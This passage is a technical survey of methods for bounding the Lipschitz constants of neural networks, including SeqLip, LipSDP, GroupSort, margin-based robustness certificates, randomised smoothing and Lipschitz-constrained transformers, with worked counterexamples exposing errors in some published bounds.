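| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

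For a ten-layer network, the SeqLip bound is 7.8 times smaller than the product bound but still 144 times the grid-search value. For AlexNet, an early large image classifier, SeqLip lowers the bound from 36 million to 5.5 million. The 5.5 million is only an estimate, because the calculation kept just the 200 largest singular values of each layer and searched for each maximum by gradient ascent, which can stop below the true maximum. Where the authors could compute the exact maximum, gradient ascent came within 1% of it.

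### LipSDP, step by step

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) bounds all the layers jointly instead of separately. Its method, LipSDP, replaces each activation function with an inequality that follows from the range of the function's slope.

1. **One unit.** Compare two inputs. Let $\Delta z$ be the change in a unit's weighted sum and $\Delta h$ the change in its output. If the slopes of $\phi$ lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then $\Delta h$ lies between $\alpha\Delta z$ and $\beta\Delta z$, so
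$$(\Delta h - \alpha\Delta z)(\beta\Delta z - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$
For ReLU this reads $\Delta h(\Delta z - \Delta h) \ge 0$.

2. **All units.** Give each unit $i$ a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$, called a multiplier, and add up the weighted inequalities. The sum is nonnegative for every pair of inputs.

3. **The certificate.** Let $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ be the changes in the network's input and output. Look for multipliers and a number $\rho$ such that
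$$\rho\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta y\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i(\Delta h_i - \alpha\Delta z_i)(\beta\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i)$$
for all values of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, including values that the network cannot produce. For any real pair of inputs the right side is nonnegative, so $\|\Delta y\| \le \sqrt\rho\,\|\Delta x\|$.

4. **The optimisation.** The left side minus the right side is a quadratic expression in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$. With one hidden layer, and with $T$ the diagonal matrix of multipliers, it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when the matrix
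$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho I + \alpha\beta\, W^{(1)\top} T W^{(1)} & -\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2} W^{(1)\top} T \\ -\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2} T W^{(1)} & T - W^{(2)\top} W^{(2)} \end{pmatrix}$$
is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. Its entries depend linearly on $\rho$ and the multipliers. Finding the smallest possible $\rho$ is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves to its global minimum.

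Fazlyab and colleagues write the same condition with the opposite sign and with multipliers half as large. In a deeper network, the weighted sums in layer $\ell$ change by $W^{(\ell)}\Delta h^{(\ell-1)}$. Each hidden unit again contributes one inequality, and the matrix grows with the number of hidden units.

Unlike the product bound, LipSDP's bound does not change when a ReLU unit's weights are rescaled by 10, as in the earlier example, because dividing that unit's multiplier by 100 compensates exactly. This requires a separate multiplier for each unit, so a faster variant that uses a single multiplier for a whole layer loses the property.

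### Two ReLU examples

Take $f(x) = a(x+1) - a(x)$, where $a$ is ReLU. Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. If the input changes by $d$, both weighted sums also change by $d$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the changes in the two hidden units, so that step 1 gives $p(d-p) \ge 0$ and $q(d-q)\ge 0$. With $\rho = 1$ and both multipliers equal to 2, the certificate follows from the identity

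$$d^2 - (p-q)^2 = 2p(d-p) + 2q(d-q) + (d-p-q)^2.$$

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the output changes by at most $|d|$ and LipSDP's bound is 1. This is the true Lipschitz constant, because $f$ has slope 1 between $x=-1$ and $x=0$.

For $f(x) = a(x) - a(-x)$, which equals $x$, the true constant is also 1, but LipSDP cannot improve on the product bound of 2. The second weighted sum now changes by $-d$, so the inequalities are $p(d-p)\ge0$ and $q(-d-q)\ge0$. The values $p = d$ and $q = -d$ satisfy both and change the output by $p - q = 2d$, so no $\rho$ below 4 can work. These values require both units to be fully on, which no input produces. LipSDP allows them because it treats the two slopes as independent.

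The biases would rule out this combination, but they cancel in step 1. A positive bias on both hidden units raises the true constant to 2, so any method that ignores biases must give at least 2. Even a bias of 0.001 doubles the constant, although it changes no output by more than 0.001.

### How tight and how fast LipSDP is

Fazlyab and colleagues compared methods on networks with five hidden layers, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, and found that LipSDP gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and CPLip. They also conclude that LipSDP's bounds nearly equal the true Lipschitz constants, because the bounds lie close to what they call a naive lower bound, the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices.

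That conclusion does not follow for ReLU networks. The product of the weight matrices is the slope matrix when every unit is on, and there may be no input that turns every unit on. For $a(x) - a(-x)$, the norm of this product is 2 and the true constant is 1, so the norm is not a lower bound on the constant. It is a lower bound on LipSDP's result, since LipSDP allows every unit to be on at once. That the two numbers are close indicates that LipSDP loses little beyond what it loses by treating the slopes as independent, but that assumption alone could still put its bound far above the true constant.

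Running time rises steeply with width. With one multiplier per unit, computing the bound for a single hidden layer on a nine-core processor took 5 seconds for 500 units and 735 seconds for 3,000. The largest network tested had 50,000 units in 500 layers and took about 12 minutes, but only because it was split into pieces of five layers and the bounds for the pieces were multiplied together. Multiplying them brings back some of the product bound's looseness. If the bound for each of the 100 pieces is 10% too high, the total is too high by a factor of about 14,000.

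*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) saves time without this loss. Most blocks of LipSDP's matrix are zero because only neighbouring layers interact. The paper uses this pattern to replace the single large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which saves more time over the original LipSDP as networks get deeper.

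### A variant that was wrong

The 2019 paper also offers a more accurate variant, which adds inequalities that link pairs of units. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, show by counterexample that this variant is invalid. For two ReLU units, the disputed inequality is

$$(\Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2)\big((\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2) - (\Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2)\big) \ge 0.$$

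Suppose the weighted sums are $(0, 1)$ at one input and $(-1.5, 0)$ at the other. They differ by $(1.5, 1)$, while the ReLU outputs differ by $(0, 1)$. The left side of the inequality is then $(-1)(0.5 + 1) = -1.5$. In the paper's scaling this should be $-3$, not the printed $-2$, but both values are negative, which is enough to refute the inequality.

The error can make a certificate worthless. The counterexample network uses tanh and approximates a cosine, so its true Lipschitz constant is close to 1, yet the coupled variant certifies every positive constant, however small. The ReLU function $a(x+1) - a(x)$ exposes the same failure. Both weighted sums change equally, so the disputed inequality becomes $-(p-q)^2 \ge 0$. This forces $p = q$, which certifies a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a function that rises from 0 to 1.

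The proof mistakenly extends an argument about a single input to changes between two inputs. At a single input, two units that share an activation function give two points on the same curve, so the slope range applies to the line between them. But the inequality concerns changes between two inputs, so the proof replaces $\phi$ with $\phi(z_i + \delta) - \phi(z_i)$, which depends on the unit's starting point $z_i$. Two units with different starting points now have different functions, and the argument about a shared curve no longer applies.

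The valid form of LipSDP, as stated in the review by Luo and colleagues, allows only a diagonal matrix of nonnegative multipliers. Someone checking a similar proof can test each new inequality on a few pairs of inputs, including pairs on opposite sides of a kink. They can also test the final bound, which is false if the network's output changes between any two sampled inputs by more than the bound permits. Passing this test does not prove the bound, since the sample may miss the region where the network is steepest.

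### Negative slopes and grouped units

Fazlyab and colleagues assume that $\alpha \ge 0$ and write that all activation functions used in deep learning meet their condition. GELU and SiLU do not, because both have negative slopes for some inputs. The derivation with diagonal multipliers also works for negative $\alpha$ if the user enters the full slope range.

Leaving out the negative part of the slope range can produce a false guarantee. If $a$ is GELU and the user enters 0 to 1.129 instead of $-0.129$ to $1.129$, LipSDP certifies a constant of 1.129 for $a(x+2.83) - a(x)$. The slope of this function reaches 1.258 at $x = -1.41$, where $a(x+2.83)$ is steepest and $a(x)$ has its most negative slope. With the correct range, LipSDP gives 1.258. It gives the same bound for $a(x+1) - a(x)$ because it ignores biases, but the true constant there is only about 0.73. A range that is too wide loosens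 the bound but keeps it valid. For example, the 2019 paper uses 0 to 1 for the sigmoid, although 0 to 0.25 is enough.

An activation function with a narrower slope range can still produce a network with a larger Lipschitz constant after training. Fazlyab and colleagues trained ReLU and leaky ReLU networks of the same architecture on MNIST until they reached 97% accuracy, and the leaky ReLU networks had the larger Lipschitz constants. With identical weights, LipSDP's bound for leaky ReLU could not exceed its bound for ReLU, because leaky ReLU's slopes all lie within ReLU's range of 0 to 1. The difference must therefore come from the trained weights.

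GroupSort needs a different inequality, because each of its outputs depends on a whole group of weighted sums. Its simplest form, MaxMin, returns the larger and the smaller of two numbers. MaxMin can be written with ReLU:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad \min(x_1,x_2) = x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, apply LipSDP to this form and obtain a constant of $\sqrt2$, although the true constant is 1. LipSDP again treats the slopes as independent, so its bound also covers the impossible case where both ReLU units are on together. Both outputs would then equal $x_1$, and a change in $x_1$ would count twice. Over ten such layers, the error could compound to a factor of 32.

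Their solution uses the facts that sorting never increases the distance between two lists and that it preserves each list's sum. The first fact gives one inequality per group, $\|\Delta z\|^2 - \|\Delta h\|^2 \ge 0$, which replaces the slope inequality in step 1. The second gives equations, whose multipliers may have either sign. The result is again a semidefinite program, and it recovers the constant of 1 for MaxMin.

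### Local constants and bound propagation

Judging a single prediction requires the Lipschitz constant only in a region around its input. Many ReLU units stay on or stay off throughout that region, so their slopes are known exactly. Bound propagation finds these units by calculating, layer by layer, an interval that contains each unit's weighted sum for every input in the region. A unit is always on (slope 1) if its interval lies above zero and always off (slope 0) if it lies below. If the interval contains zero, the slope remains undecided.

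Fast-Lip, a method that Luo and colleagues describe, uses these three cases to bound the gradient. With one hidden layer, unit $i$ contributes $W^{(2)}_{ji} W^{(1)}_{ik}$ to the slope of score $j$ in input $k$ when it is on, nothing when it is off, and anything in between when it is undecided. Adding up the smallest contributions and, separately, the largest gives an interval for each slope. The larger absolute value of the interval's two ends bounds the size of that slope, and combining these values over all inputs bounds the length of the gradient. The review's printed formula omits the absolute values, so for a slope between $-3$ and 1 it would give 1 instead of 3.

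For $a(x) - a(-x)$ with $x$ between 0.5 and 1.5, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so the method gives the exact constant, 1. For $x$ between $-0.5$ and 1.5, each unit can be on or off, and the bound goes back to 2. Cutting this interval at zero gives 1 on each part, and so 1 overall. Such cuts can tighten the bound, but their number grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

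Intervals also help with smooth activation functions. If a GELU unit's weighted sum stays between 2 and 3, its slope stays between 1.012 and 1.085, which is much narrower than GELU's full range. For tanh on the same interval, the slope stays between 0.010 and 0.071. Using these narrower ranges in LipSDP's inequality gives a local bound. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) comes with software, LipSDP-Local, for computing local constants in this framework.

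Exact methods instead account for both states, on and off, of every undecided unit. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, encodes these states in an integer program, where some variables must be whole numbers, and uses a standard solver to search for the largest slope. It computes exact Lipschitz constants for ReLU networks on a bounded region, in the 1-norm and the maximum norm. With $k$ undecided units there are up to $2^k$ cases, though a solver can often rule out many of them together.

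An exact calculation can go wrong at kinks. The function $a(x) - a(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But both units switch at $x = 0$, and assigning slope 1 to each there gives a total slope of 2. Luo and colleagues report that choosing the slope at each kink freely yields exactly the network's Clarke sub-differential, but they make no exception for cases like this one, which contradicts their statement. An enumeration avoids the problem by counting only activation patterns that hold throughout a region with nonzero volume.

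### Choosing a method

| Method | Tightness | Cost and size | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | Loosest | One spectral norm per layer; AlexNet | Any with a known Lipschitz constant |
| SeqLip | Up to 7.8 times tighter than the product bound in small networks | Exact search up to about 20 units per layer; AlexNet by approximation | Slopes from 0 to 1, extendable to other bounded ranges |
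| LipSDP | Tighter than SeqLip on MNIST networks | Minutes for 3,000 units in one layer, or for 50,000 in pieces | Any bounded slope range; GroupSort with other inequalities |
| Fast-Lip | Local; loosens as more units become undecided | Intervals and slope bounds computed layer by layer | ReLU |
| LipMIP | Exact on a bounded region | Up to $2^k$ cases for $k$ undecided units | ReLU |

The sizes come from tests in 2018 and 2019, and newer hardware would raise them. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues ranks the methods in the same order by computation, describing LipSDP and LipMIP as giving much stronger guarantees but requiring considerably more of it. The review also covers CLEVER, which estimates a local Lipschitz constant from the largest gradients in a random sample. CLEVER scales well and often comes close to the true value, but its estimate may be too low, so it is not a guarantee.

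Semidefinite conditions also take a lot of computation to impose during training. Juston and colleagues derive a construction for residual networks from LipSDP's matrix condition and test it on 121 tabular datasets. They say that training on image datasets such as CIFAR-10 would take a prohibitive amount of computation because the convolutional layers need many channels.

No finite global bound exists for a transformer with standard attention, so none of the five methods in the table gives one. A local bound would need an interval for every attention weight and for the slope of every activation function.

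## Guaranteeing the decision with margins and networks built to be stable

The bounds so far limit how much a network's scores can change. Users of a classifier mostly care about the predicted class, which changes only when another score overtakes the highest one. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gives a distance the input can move without changing the predicted class. Bounds computed after training are usually too large to give a useful distance, so many researchers design the network to have a small Lipschitz constant from the start.

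### The margin certificate

Let the score vector $F$ be $L$-Lipschitz in the 2-norm, and let the margin at input $x$ be $m$. For the predicted class $y$ and any other class $j$,

$$F_y - F_j = (e_y - e_j)\cdot F,$$

where $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The vector $e_y - e_j$ has length $\sqrt2$, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|$. The difference is at least $m$ to begin with, so it stays positive as long as

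$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

No perturbation of that size can change the class, though two scores may tie at exactly this distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call the right-hand side a certificate in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such guarantees, and point out that computing it takes only one pass through the network once $L$ is known. In other $p$-norms, the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This factor is 2 for the maximum norm and 1 for the 1-norm.

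The small ReLU network from the beginning has $L = 2\sqrt2$ and a margin of 5 at $(2,1)$, so its certificate there is $5/(\sqrt2\,L) = 1.25$. The nearest input at which the two scores tie is $(1.5, -0.5)$, at a distance of 1.58. The certificate is smaller than this distance because it is calculated as if the scores could change at their maximum rate in exactly the direction that closes the gap between them. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores, $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, instead of by $\sqrt2\,L = 4$, gives the exact distance.

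The formula requires a constant for the whole score vector, and using a constant for each separate score can produce a false guarantee. For example, the scores $x$ and $-x$ each have constant 1, but together they have constant $\sqrt2$. At $x = 0.5$ the margin is 1 and the class changes at a distance of 0.5. The formula with $L = 1$ would certify a distance of 0.71.

A common test radius for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, is $36/255 \approx 0.141$ in the 2-norm, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For $L = 1$, certifying this radius requires a margin of $\sqrt2 \times 0.141 \approx 0.2$. The radius corresponds to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or changing all 3,072 values in the image by about two thirds of a step each.

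The size of a margin $m$ is informative only relative to the Lipschitz constant $L$, because multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by 10 and leaves the certificate unchanged. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, a standard network, has a margin of 10.2, which drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius is 0.24.

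### Holding every layer to norm 1

If every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and every activation function has slopes between $-1$ and 1, the product bound limits the whole network's Lipschitz constant to 1. The simplest way to meet the condition on the weights is spectral normalisation, which divides each matrix by its spectral norm, but this also shrinks directions that the matrix already shrank. For example, a matrix that doubles lengths in one direction and reduces them to a tenth in another will, after normalisation, preserve lengths in the first direction and reduce them to a twentieth in the second. Ten such layers in a row would reduce lengths in the second direction by a factor of about $10^{13}$.

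Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they preserve the length of every vector. Training can produce them in several ways.

- A penalty $\frac{\beta}{2}\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$, which adds up the squared entries of $W^\top W - I$, pulls each weight matrix towards orthogonality. It competes with the classification loss, so the matrix comes close without any guarantee of getting there.
- A formula can turn any square matrix $\theta$ into an orthogonal one, and training then adjusts $\theta$ freely. One such formula is the matrix exponential $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$. In two dimensions, if $\theta - \theta^\top$ has off-diagonal entries $-t$ and $t$, the result is a rotation by the angle $t$.
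- The Björck iteration repeats $W \leftarrow W\big(I + \tfrac12(I - W^\top W)\big)$. Each singular value $s$, the factor by which $W$ stretches one of its axes, becomes $s(3 - s^2)/2$. A value of 0.5 grows to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps.
- The optimiser can move along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that every update ends on it.

Some of these methods cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform, an alternative to the matrix exponential that requires less computation, cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses a direction.

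For a convolutional layer, these methods must constrain the whole layer, not just its filter. If the signal wraps round at its ends, a Fourier transform splits the layer into one small matrix per frequency, and the layer has norm at most 1 exactly when each matrix does. The earlier filter $(1,1,1)$ multiplies the component at frequency $\omega$ by $1 + 2\cos\omega$, which ranges from $-1$ to 3. Dividing the filter by 3 brings the norm to 1 but considerably shrinks the components at many frequencies. LipNeXt, a 2026 design by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson for models with billions of parameters, avoids learned filters by alternating orthogonal matrices with fixed shifts of the image, both of which preserve length.

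### Why plain ReLU networks cannot compute the absolute value

With norm-1 layers, the product bound is the same for every activation function with slopes between $-1$ and 1. The choice of activation still affects which functions within that bound the network can compute. Huster and colleagues showed in 2018 that ReLU networks with norm-constrained weights cannot compute $|x|$, even though its Lipschitz constant is 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse gave a more general explanation in 2019.

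If such a network computed $|x|$, its slope would be 1 or $-1$ at every $x$ other than 0. That slope is a product of weight matrices and on-off matrices, none of which can lengthen a vector, so it can have size 1 only if no layer shortens the vector it receives. In the first hidden layer, every unit with a nonzero weight must therefore be on, since switching it off would remove part of the vector. This holds at almost every $x$, so none of these units ever switches, and the layer's output traces a straight line as $x$ varies. The same argument then applies to each later layer, so the whole network computes a straight line and cannot compute $|x|$.

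Adding layers or biases does not help. The proof assumes only that the slopes lie between 0 and 1, so it also covers leaky ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. It does not cover nonlinear activation functions that can avoid shrinking the gradient, a property called gradient norm preservation. The absolute value function has this property because its slope is always 1 or $-1$.

For one hidden layer, the loss can be calculated directly. If the network computes $s\,|x|$, its slope changes by $2s$ from left to right. A ReLU unit with incoming weight $w_i$ and outgoing weight $v_i$ contributes at most $|v_i w_i|$ to that change. These products sum to at most $\|v\|\,\|w\| \le 1$, so $s$ is at most $\tfrac12$. The same reasoning gives the other values below. CReLU replaces each weighted sum $z$ with the pair $\max(0,z)$ and $\max(0,-z)$.

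| Activation function | Largest $s$ for which one hidden layer computes $s\,\lvert x\rvert$ |
|---|---|
| GELU divided by 1.129 | 0.44, far from zero |
| Leaky ReLU ($\alpha = 0.01$) | 0.495 |
| ReLU | 0.5 |
| CReLU | 0.71 |
| Absolute value | 1 |
| MaxMin | 1 |

A smaller $s$ weakens the certificate even where the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a classifier decides whether $|x| > 1$ from the sign of a single score. Its certified radius is then the size of the score divided by the Lipschitz bound $L$. With $L = 1$, the score $|x| - 1$ certifies a radius of 2 at $x = 3$, which is the true distance to the boundary. Under the same bound, the ReLU network can only produce $\tfrac12(|x| - 1)$, which has the same boundary but certifies a radius of 1.

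### GroupSort, residual layers and smoothing

GroupSort solves the problem with weights of norm 1. In its two-unit form, MaxMin, the calculation takes three steps.

1. The first layer has weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ and produces $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$.
2. MaxMin sorts them into $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$.
3. The last layer has weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ and returns $|x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|$.

Sorting only changes the order of the numbers, so the gradient keeps its full length on the way back.

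Anil and colleagues also proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks with a single output can approximate any Lipschitz function with the same constant arbitrarily closely on a compact set. The proof depends on being able to take the maximum or minimum of two networks without raising the constant. For a target function $g$ and any two points, some network agrees with $g$ at both. If one point is fixed and the other varies, the maximum of finitely many such networks stays above $g - \varepsilon$ everywhere and agrees with $g$ at the fixed point. The minimum of finitely many of these maxima, for different fixed points, then lies between $g - \varepsilon$ and $g + \varepsilon$ everywhere.

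The theorem applies to the maximum norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not immediately carry over to the 2-norm. Computing a maximum requires placing two networks side by side. In the maximum norm the pair still has constant 1, but in the 2-norm the general bound that Luo and colleagues prove for such pairs rises to $\sqrt2$. Classifiers with more than two classes normally have one output per class, and Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem, in any norm, for networks with several outputs.

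ReLU can also reach the full slope if the layer has a skip connection. One design, the convex potential layer, computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

The residual layer $x - 2\,W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)/\|W\|_2^2$ has the Jacobian $I - 2\,W^\top D W/\|W\|_2^2$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes. Since those slopes lie between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues of this symmetric matrix lie between $-1$ and 1, and the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With a single input, $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, it computes $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a compact set. The limitation therefore applies to ReLU in plain layers, not to ReLU in general.

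Replacing ReLU with GELU would break this layer's guarantee, because GELU's slope reaches 1.129, which gives an eigenvalue of $-1.258$. Dividing GELU by 1.129 does not restore the guarantee, because its negative slopes still allow an eigenvalue of 1.229. The residual construction by Juston and colleagues adapts to the activation function by taking its slope range as an input. They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% on their tabular datasets over SLL, an earlier residual layer with constant 1.

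Later activation functions produce several outputs per unit. *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) uses "saturated polyactivations", whose matrix of slopes has norm 1 at almost every input. One example is CReLU, and another turns $x$ into $\tfrac12(x + \sin x)$ and $\tfrac12(x - \sin x)$. The slopes of these two outputs are never negative and always add to 1, so the function preserves length in the 1-norm. In the 2-norm its slope falls as low as 0.71, so the activation function has to match the norm of the guarantee. It is also not enough for the activation function alone to preserve length, as CReLU's 0.71 in the table shows. CReLU keeps the full slope on both sides of zero, but on separate outputs, and a row of weights with norm 1 cannot give full weight to both.

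Kuang and Lin use the 1-norm and the maximum norm partly because checking a matrix in these norms requires only column or row sums. For a $d \times d$ matrix, the time grows like $d^2$, compared with $d^3$ for the spectral norm.

Randomised smoothing makes the activation function irrelevant. It adds random normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two most frequent classes, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. Each $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is then $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz in the input, whatever network is underneath, and the certified radius is

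$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

For $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.32. The user has to estimate the two probabilities by running the network many times, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

### Training for wide margins and measuring the result

A network with Lipschitz constant $L = 1$ may still have margins close to zero, and its certificates, though correct, then cover radii too small to be useful. Training therefore has to reward wide margins. One loss function is zero when the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by at least $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target radius, and otherwise grows with the shortfall.

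GloRo, a method from 2021, adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. The network certifies an input exactly when the artificial class does not win. With $L = 1$ and a radius of $\varepsilon = 36/255$, top two scores of 0.90 and 0.75 give the artificial class a score of about 0.95, which is the highest, so the network abstains.

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose predictions are guaranteed not to change within a stated radius. If a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and 60 of those 80 have a wide enough margin, its certified accuracy is 60%. The measure includes correctness because a wrong prediction with a wide enough margin is also guaranteed not to change.

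Dividing the scores of any $L$-Lipschitz classifier by $L$ gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1 without changing its predictions, so enforcing that constant does not in itself reduce accuracy. Requiring wide margins is what reduces it. A temperature setting in a common loss function controls this tradeoff. Raising the temperature increases certified accuracy at large radii but further reduces clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed images.

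Brau and colleagues do not rank the designs, including LipNeXt and the 2025 network BRONet, because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and target radius. Readers can compare certified accuracies only if each is reported with the norm, radius, clean accuracy and amount of extra training data.

Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points. At that rate, ten times as much data would add about 17 points. Adding images made by a generative model to the training set has raised certified accuracy by as much as 8 points in some experiments.

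For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, which used 300 million generated images, reaches 74% accuracy under known attacks, but no proof rules out a stronger attack. Under the scaling law fitted in the same work, accuracy plateaus at about 90%, and reaching that level would take on the order of $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as it took to reach 74%.

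Certified accuracy can also be wrong because of the software that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray formally verified a certifier and found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Rounding can cause errors because the theorem concerns exact numbers and the program uses approximate ones. Power iteration can also cause them by underestimating the spectral norm, which inflates the certified radius. Gram iteration avoids this underestimate by approaching the norm from above.

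### Transformers under a Lipschitz constraint

A transformer needs more changes than a convolutional network because standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) make four changes to the architecture and train language models that keep a Lipschitz bound throughout training.

- Each skip connection computes $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac1N\,\text{block}(x)$ in a network with $N$ layers. If each block has constant 1, so does the sum, and the bound no longer doubles with each layer.
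- Attention divides the products inside the softmax by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$ and multiplies its output by $\tfrac13$.
- GELU divided by 1.129 replaces squared ReLU, whose slope has no limit.
- Layer normalisation disappears, along with the other steps that usually keep training stable.

They also limit the norm of every weight matrix after each update. Such limits work best with the Muon optimiser, whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, an update adds at most $\eta$ to a matrix's norm $w$, while decay removes $\lambda\eta w$. The norm therefore cannot grow beyond $1/\lambda$. AdamW, the more common optimiser, has no such limit.

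The largest models have 145 million parameters and predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text from the internet.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Weight norms up to 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Weight norms up to 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
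| LipsFormer, an earlier design | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| New architecture without weight limits | none | 0.7 billion | training failed |

Matching the baseline took four times as much text and a bound of $10^{264}$ on the constant. With a bound that large, a margin of 1 guarantees the prediction only against perturbations far smaller than any rounding error, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

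Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it looks, because Newhouse and colleagues measure vectors by their root mean square, the 2-norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. In a vector of 50,000 token scores, a root-mean-square change of 1 allows a single score to change by about 224.

The true constants may be much smaller than these bounds. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the model with the $10^{264}$ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model operates far from the bound's worst case. The constrained models also trained stably without any normalisation, while the same architecture without weight limits did not.

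Results were better on small problems. A model with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. On CIFAR-10, two simple feedforward networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619 each classified about 45% of clean images correctly. As adversarial perturbations grew, the network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy. This comparison was measured on 2,000 images and does not certify robustness.

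Implementation details can invalidate a Lipschitz bound. LipsFormer replaces every component that has no finite Lipschitz constant, but Newhouse and colleagues point out that its published code sets the small constant $\varepsilon$ in one normalisation step to zero. The slope of that step is then unbounded, so a finite bound may be impossible.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites several works that use Lipschitz control to certify transformers, especially for images, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider these methods better suited to stabilising training. For text, a radius in the 2-norm is also hard to interpret, because text changes in discrete steps. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher instead bound each layer with respect to the number of edits to the text, so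 the certified radius is a number of insertions, deletions and replacements.

### The objection that a classifier is discontinuous

Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, argue that the Lipschitz constant is the wrong measure of stability for classification. A function that assigns class labels must jump somewhere unless it is constant or its domain is disconnected, and a jump makes its Lipschitz constant infinite. By that measure, a rule with a single boundary is as unstable as one that changes class at every rational number.

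If a gap separates the classes, the Lipschitz constant is finite but depends on the arbitrary choice of labels. Suppose one class lies below $-0.01$ and the other above 0.01. The constant is 50 with labels 0 and 1, and 50,000 with labels 0 and 1,000, although the classification problem is the same.

Brau and colleagues agree that no classifier can be Lipschitz unless it is constant, but reply that certificates concern the scores. These can be continuous even though the label jumps. At a boundary between classes the margin is zero, so the certified radius is also zero, and no stability is certified where the label changes. The objection does apply to calling a classifier stable because its scores have a small Lipschitz constant. Rescaling the scores changes that constant at will but doesn't change the ratio of margin to constant, which gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

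Liu and Hansen propose to measure that distance directly. Let $h(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point with a different label, where every point outside the domain $M$ counts as having a label of its own. The class stability of a classifier $f$ is

$$S(f) = \int_M h(x)\,dx.$$

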